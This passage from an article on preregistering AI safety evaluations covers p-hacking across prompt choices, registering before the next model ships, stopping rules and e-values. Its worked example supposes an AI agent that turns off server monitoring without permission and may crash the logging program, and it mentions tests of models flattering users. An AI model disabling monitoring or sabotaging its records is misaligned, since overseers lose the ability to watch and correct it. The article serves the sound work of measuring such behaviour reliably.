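Vaccaro tested how much such choices can matter by measuring anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned beforehand to pull an estimate toward it. The experiment covered all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale used. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. By choosing which combinations to report, a researcher could have claimed strong anchoring, no anchoring or a reverse effect.

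Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, and the experiment doesn't measure how often researchers pick favorable combinations. But it shows that a reader who sees one combination may learn little about the others.

In Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers specify the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the grader's instructions and how they will handle refusals and retries. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. Without that history, someone could try many versions and register only the one that worked. A plan may include stages that depend on earlier results, as long as the researcher specifies the rule for each change in advance.

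Registration still matters when a new experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes the problem worse, because expense no longer discourages people from trying again. Published code doesn't replace registration either, because it lets others rerun only the reported version of the test, not the attempts that came before it.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though this is Gringras's judgment, not a survey result. Gringras preregistered the paper's main study, which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that manages a model's steps), with 60,112 scored evaluations.

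The study also shows how to handle a plan that goes wrong. Gringras discovered that one registered set of questions, meant to test whether models flatter users, didn't measure a safety property. He added a proper test in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions in the paper as a comparison. The paper labels a later experiment exploratory because it was designed after the main results.

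Gringras's study also gives a good reason to name the grader in advance. It used a language model to score refusals, and rescoring them with a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Registering before the model arrives

A registration date proves little if the evaluator could already have run the test on the model privately. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterward. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to decide which models qualify.

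The researchers tried this on two questions where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect when a model labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

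For the reviews, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared on the next model, as did 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers then registered their own experiment in March 2026. The first suitable model released afterward was xAI's Grok 4.20, and six of the seven false effects found on the preceding model did not appear on it.

The diary result needs careful interpretation because each rate came from only 100 pairs of days. A hundred coin tosses give at least 53 heads 31% of the time, so if the models had answered by tossing coins, about 69% of the false effects would have disappeared on the next attempt, close to the 73% observed. The experiment therefore shows that a fresh test removes many false effects, whether they came from tuning or luck, but not that tricks tuned to one model usually fail on another.

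In the period studied, the average wait for the next suitable model was about two weeks. A safety evaluator usually can't wait for a different model, because they need to test the one awaiting release, but they can develop the prompts and grader on the previous version and register the plan before gaining access to the new one. The International Network's guide defines preregistration similarly and calls it best practice, though only in its glossary. Its definition includes approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before preparing to test the model.

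### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose a search has found that an AI agent that maintains a company's servers sometimes turns off their monitoring software. The evaluator now wants to know whether it does this in more or fewer than 0.1% of ordinary runs. The plan could read as follows.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claim | On ordinary maintenance requests, the agent turns off monitoring without permission in fewer than 0.1% of runs. |
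| Sampling unit | One run on one new request, with an empty memory and a limit of 200,000 tokens. |
| Prompts | 10,890 requests, drawn at random from last year's records and numbered before testing. None played a part in the search. |
| Model | The exact version, settings, instructions and tools. If any of them changes, the test ends undecided. |
| Grader | A named model version with fixed instructions flags transcripts. A flag counts as a hit if two people who read the transcript both confirm it. |
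| Maximum budget | 10,890 samples or 600 million tokens, whichever comes first. |
| Failed runs | The grader scores whatever transcript exists. If it shows no hit, the evaluator reruns the request once. A second failure counts as a hit for a "below" verdict and as a clean sample for an "above" verdict. |
| Restarts | None after a hit. If a software fault forces a restart, the report includes every earlier sample and explains the fault. |
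| Earlier work | The number of prompts, settings and graders tried during development, with their results. |

The stopping rule has two looks at the data for declaring the rate above 0.1% and two for declaring it below. It allows a 5% chance of making each declaration wrongly, split into 1% at the first look and 4% at the second.

| What happens | Verdict | Error spent |
|---|---|---|
| Third hit by sample 436 | Above 0.1% | 1% |
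| Sixth hit by sample 2,470 | Above 0.1% | 4% |
| No hits in the first 4,603 samples | Below 0.1% | 1% |
| Fewer than six hits in 10,890 samples | Below 0.1% | 4% |
| Sixth hit after sample 2,470 | Undecided | – |

Each number comes from the binomial formula. For example, at a hit rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of three or more hits in 436 samples is just under 1%. Adding the two shares slightly overstates the error rates, which are actually about 4.6%, because the looks use some of the same data.

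In the running example, the third hit came on sample 1,000. That is too late for the first look, so the evaluator keeps sampling until the sixth hit. If the true rate is 0.3%, the sixth hit has about an 82% chance of coming by sample 2,470. The next table shows how the whole plan performs.

| True hit rate | Declared above 0.1% | Declared below 0.1% | Undecided | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
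| 0.01% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 6,900 |
| 0.05% | 0.3% | 55% | 45% | 8,900 |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 91% | 5,900 |
| 0.3% | 76% | 0% | 24% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 360 |

At an average of 50,000 tokens a run, the full 10,890 samples would use about 545 million tokens, which leaves some room under the cap for reruns. If the tokens run out first, the verdict is "undecided".

The rule for failed runs matters because the behavior may cause the failure. An agent that turns off monitoring software might also crash the program that records its actions. If half of all hits ended in a crash and the evaluator discarded crashed runs, the measured rate would be about half the true one. Thomas and colleagues reran each unusable answer once and then excluded it, which is reasonable for food diaries but could hide sabotage. Rerunning a failed request gives it a second chance to produce a hit, but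 if 1% of runs fail, this raises the measured rate by at most about 1% of its value.

The evaluator should write the statement for an undecided test before seeing any results, when nobody knows whom it will disappoint. If the sixth hit came on sample 5,000, it might read:

"This test did not determine whether the rate is above or below the 0.1% limit, so it does not show that the model meets the limit. We confirmed six hits in 5,000 samples. A 95% interval that allows for early stopping runs from 0.02% to 0.35%."

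The interval is the Beta(1, 100) confidence sequence described earlier. The plan should name it because an evaluator who chose among several intervals afterward could pick the most favorable one.

### Can anyone enforce the plan?

Advocates of e-values doubt that such stopping rules work in practice. Ramdas and Wang call a ban on unplanned looks "the current solution, which cannot be enforced". An evaluator could see the third hit on sample 1,000 and then claim to have planned from the start to stop at three.

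Honest evaluators can also be unable to follow a plan, for example because of budget cuts or slow recruitment. *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, by Ly, Boehm and colleagues, gives both examples and notes that a group sequential design's guarantee holds only up to the planned maximum and only if investigators follow the stopping rule. With an e-process, a reviewer doesn't have to check whether they followed it. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives the example of pooling several finished trials whose investigators never agreed on a common stopping rule. Two laboratories that test the same model independently would be in the same position.

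Ly and colleagues illustrate the reduction in sample size with 61 attempts to replicate a psychology experiment. A fixed-sample test planned for 22 people per group would have found the effect in 48 attempts. An e-process allowed up to 37 per group found it in 51, using an average of 17 per group. But its longest runs needed many more people than the fixed test, and Ly and colleagues say the largest sample a sequential test may need is typically 40–70% larger than the fixed sample.

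Critics reply that most of the plan has nothing to do with when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* treats monitoring results, selecting what to report and choosing the analysis as separate parts of a study, each of which can invalidate a result. An e-process protects only against errors from monitoring. If an evaluator runs 20 independent e-processes with different prompts on a model that meets the limit and reports only the most striking one, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 64%.

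*The Dark Side of Sequential Testing* simulated a researcher who used the SPRT but cheated, for example by running several tests in parallel or changing the order of the observations. Single tricks and moderate combinations of them raised the false positive rate from 5% to between 6% and 19%. Extreme filtering of unfavorable data raised it to 99%.

The advocates accept this point. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "e-hacking" for reporting only the best of several bets, the mistake described earlier. Ly and colleagues give the example of a researcher who collects 90 observations and drops 50 as outliers because they weakened the evidence. That amounts to stopping at 40 after seeing all 90, which no valid stopping rule allows. They recommend registering the e-process before collecting data.

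So the disagreement is only about the timing of looks and the maximum sample size. An evaluator who uses an e-process can leave these out, but still has to register the prompts, model, grader, treatment of failed runs and the bet.

According to Ramdas and colleagues, registering the bet has the added benefit of revealing which alternative the investigator takes seriously. Suppose a developer tests whether a model exceeds a 0.1% limit by betting on a rate of 30%. Each clean sample would cut the wealth by about 30%, so even a model with a true rate of 1% would almost never fail the test. A reviewer who saw that bet in advance could reject it as implausible.

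A registry cannot stop a determined evaluator from secretly running the test before registering. Vaccaro concedes this but argues that a public record makes lying riskier and easier to detect. When the evaluator reaches the model through a company's servers, the company's usage records also provide an outside check, because they show how many runs took place before and after the registration date.
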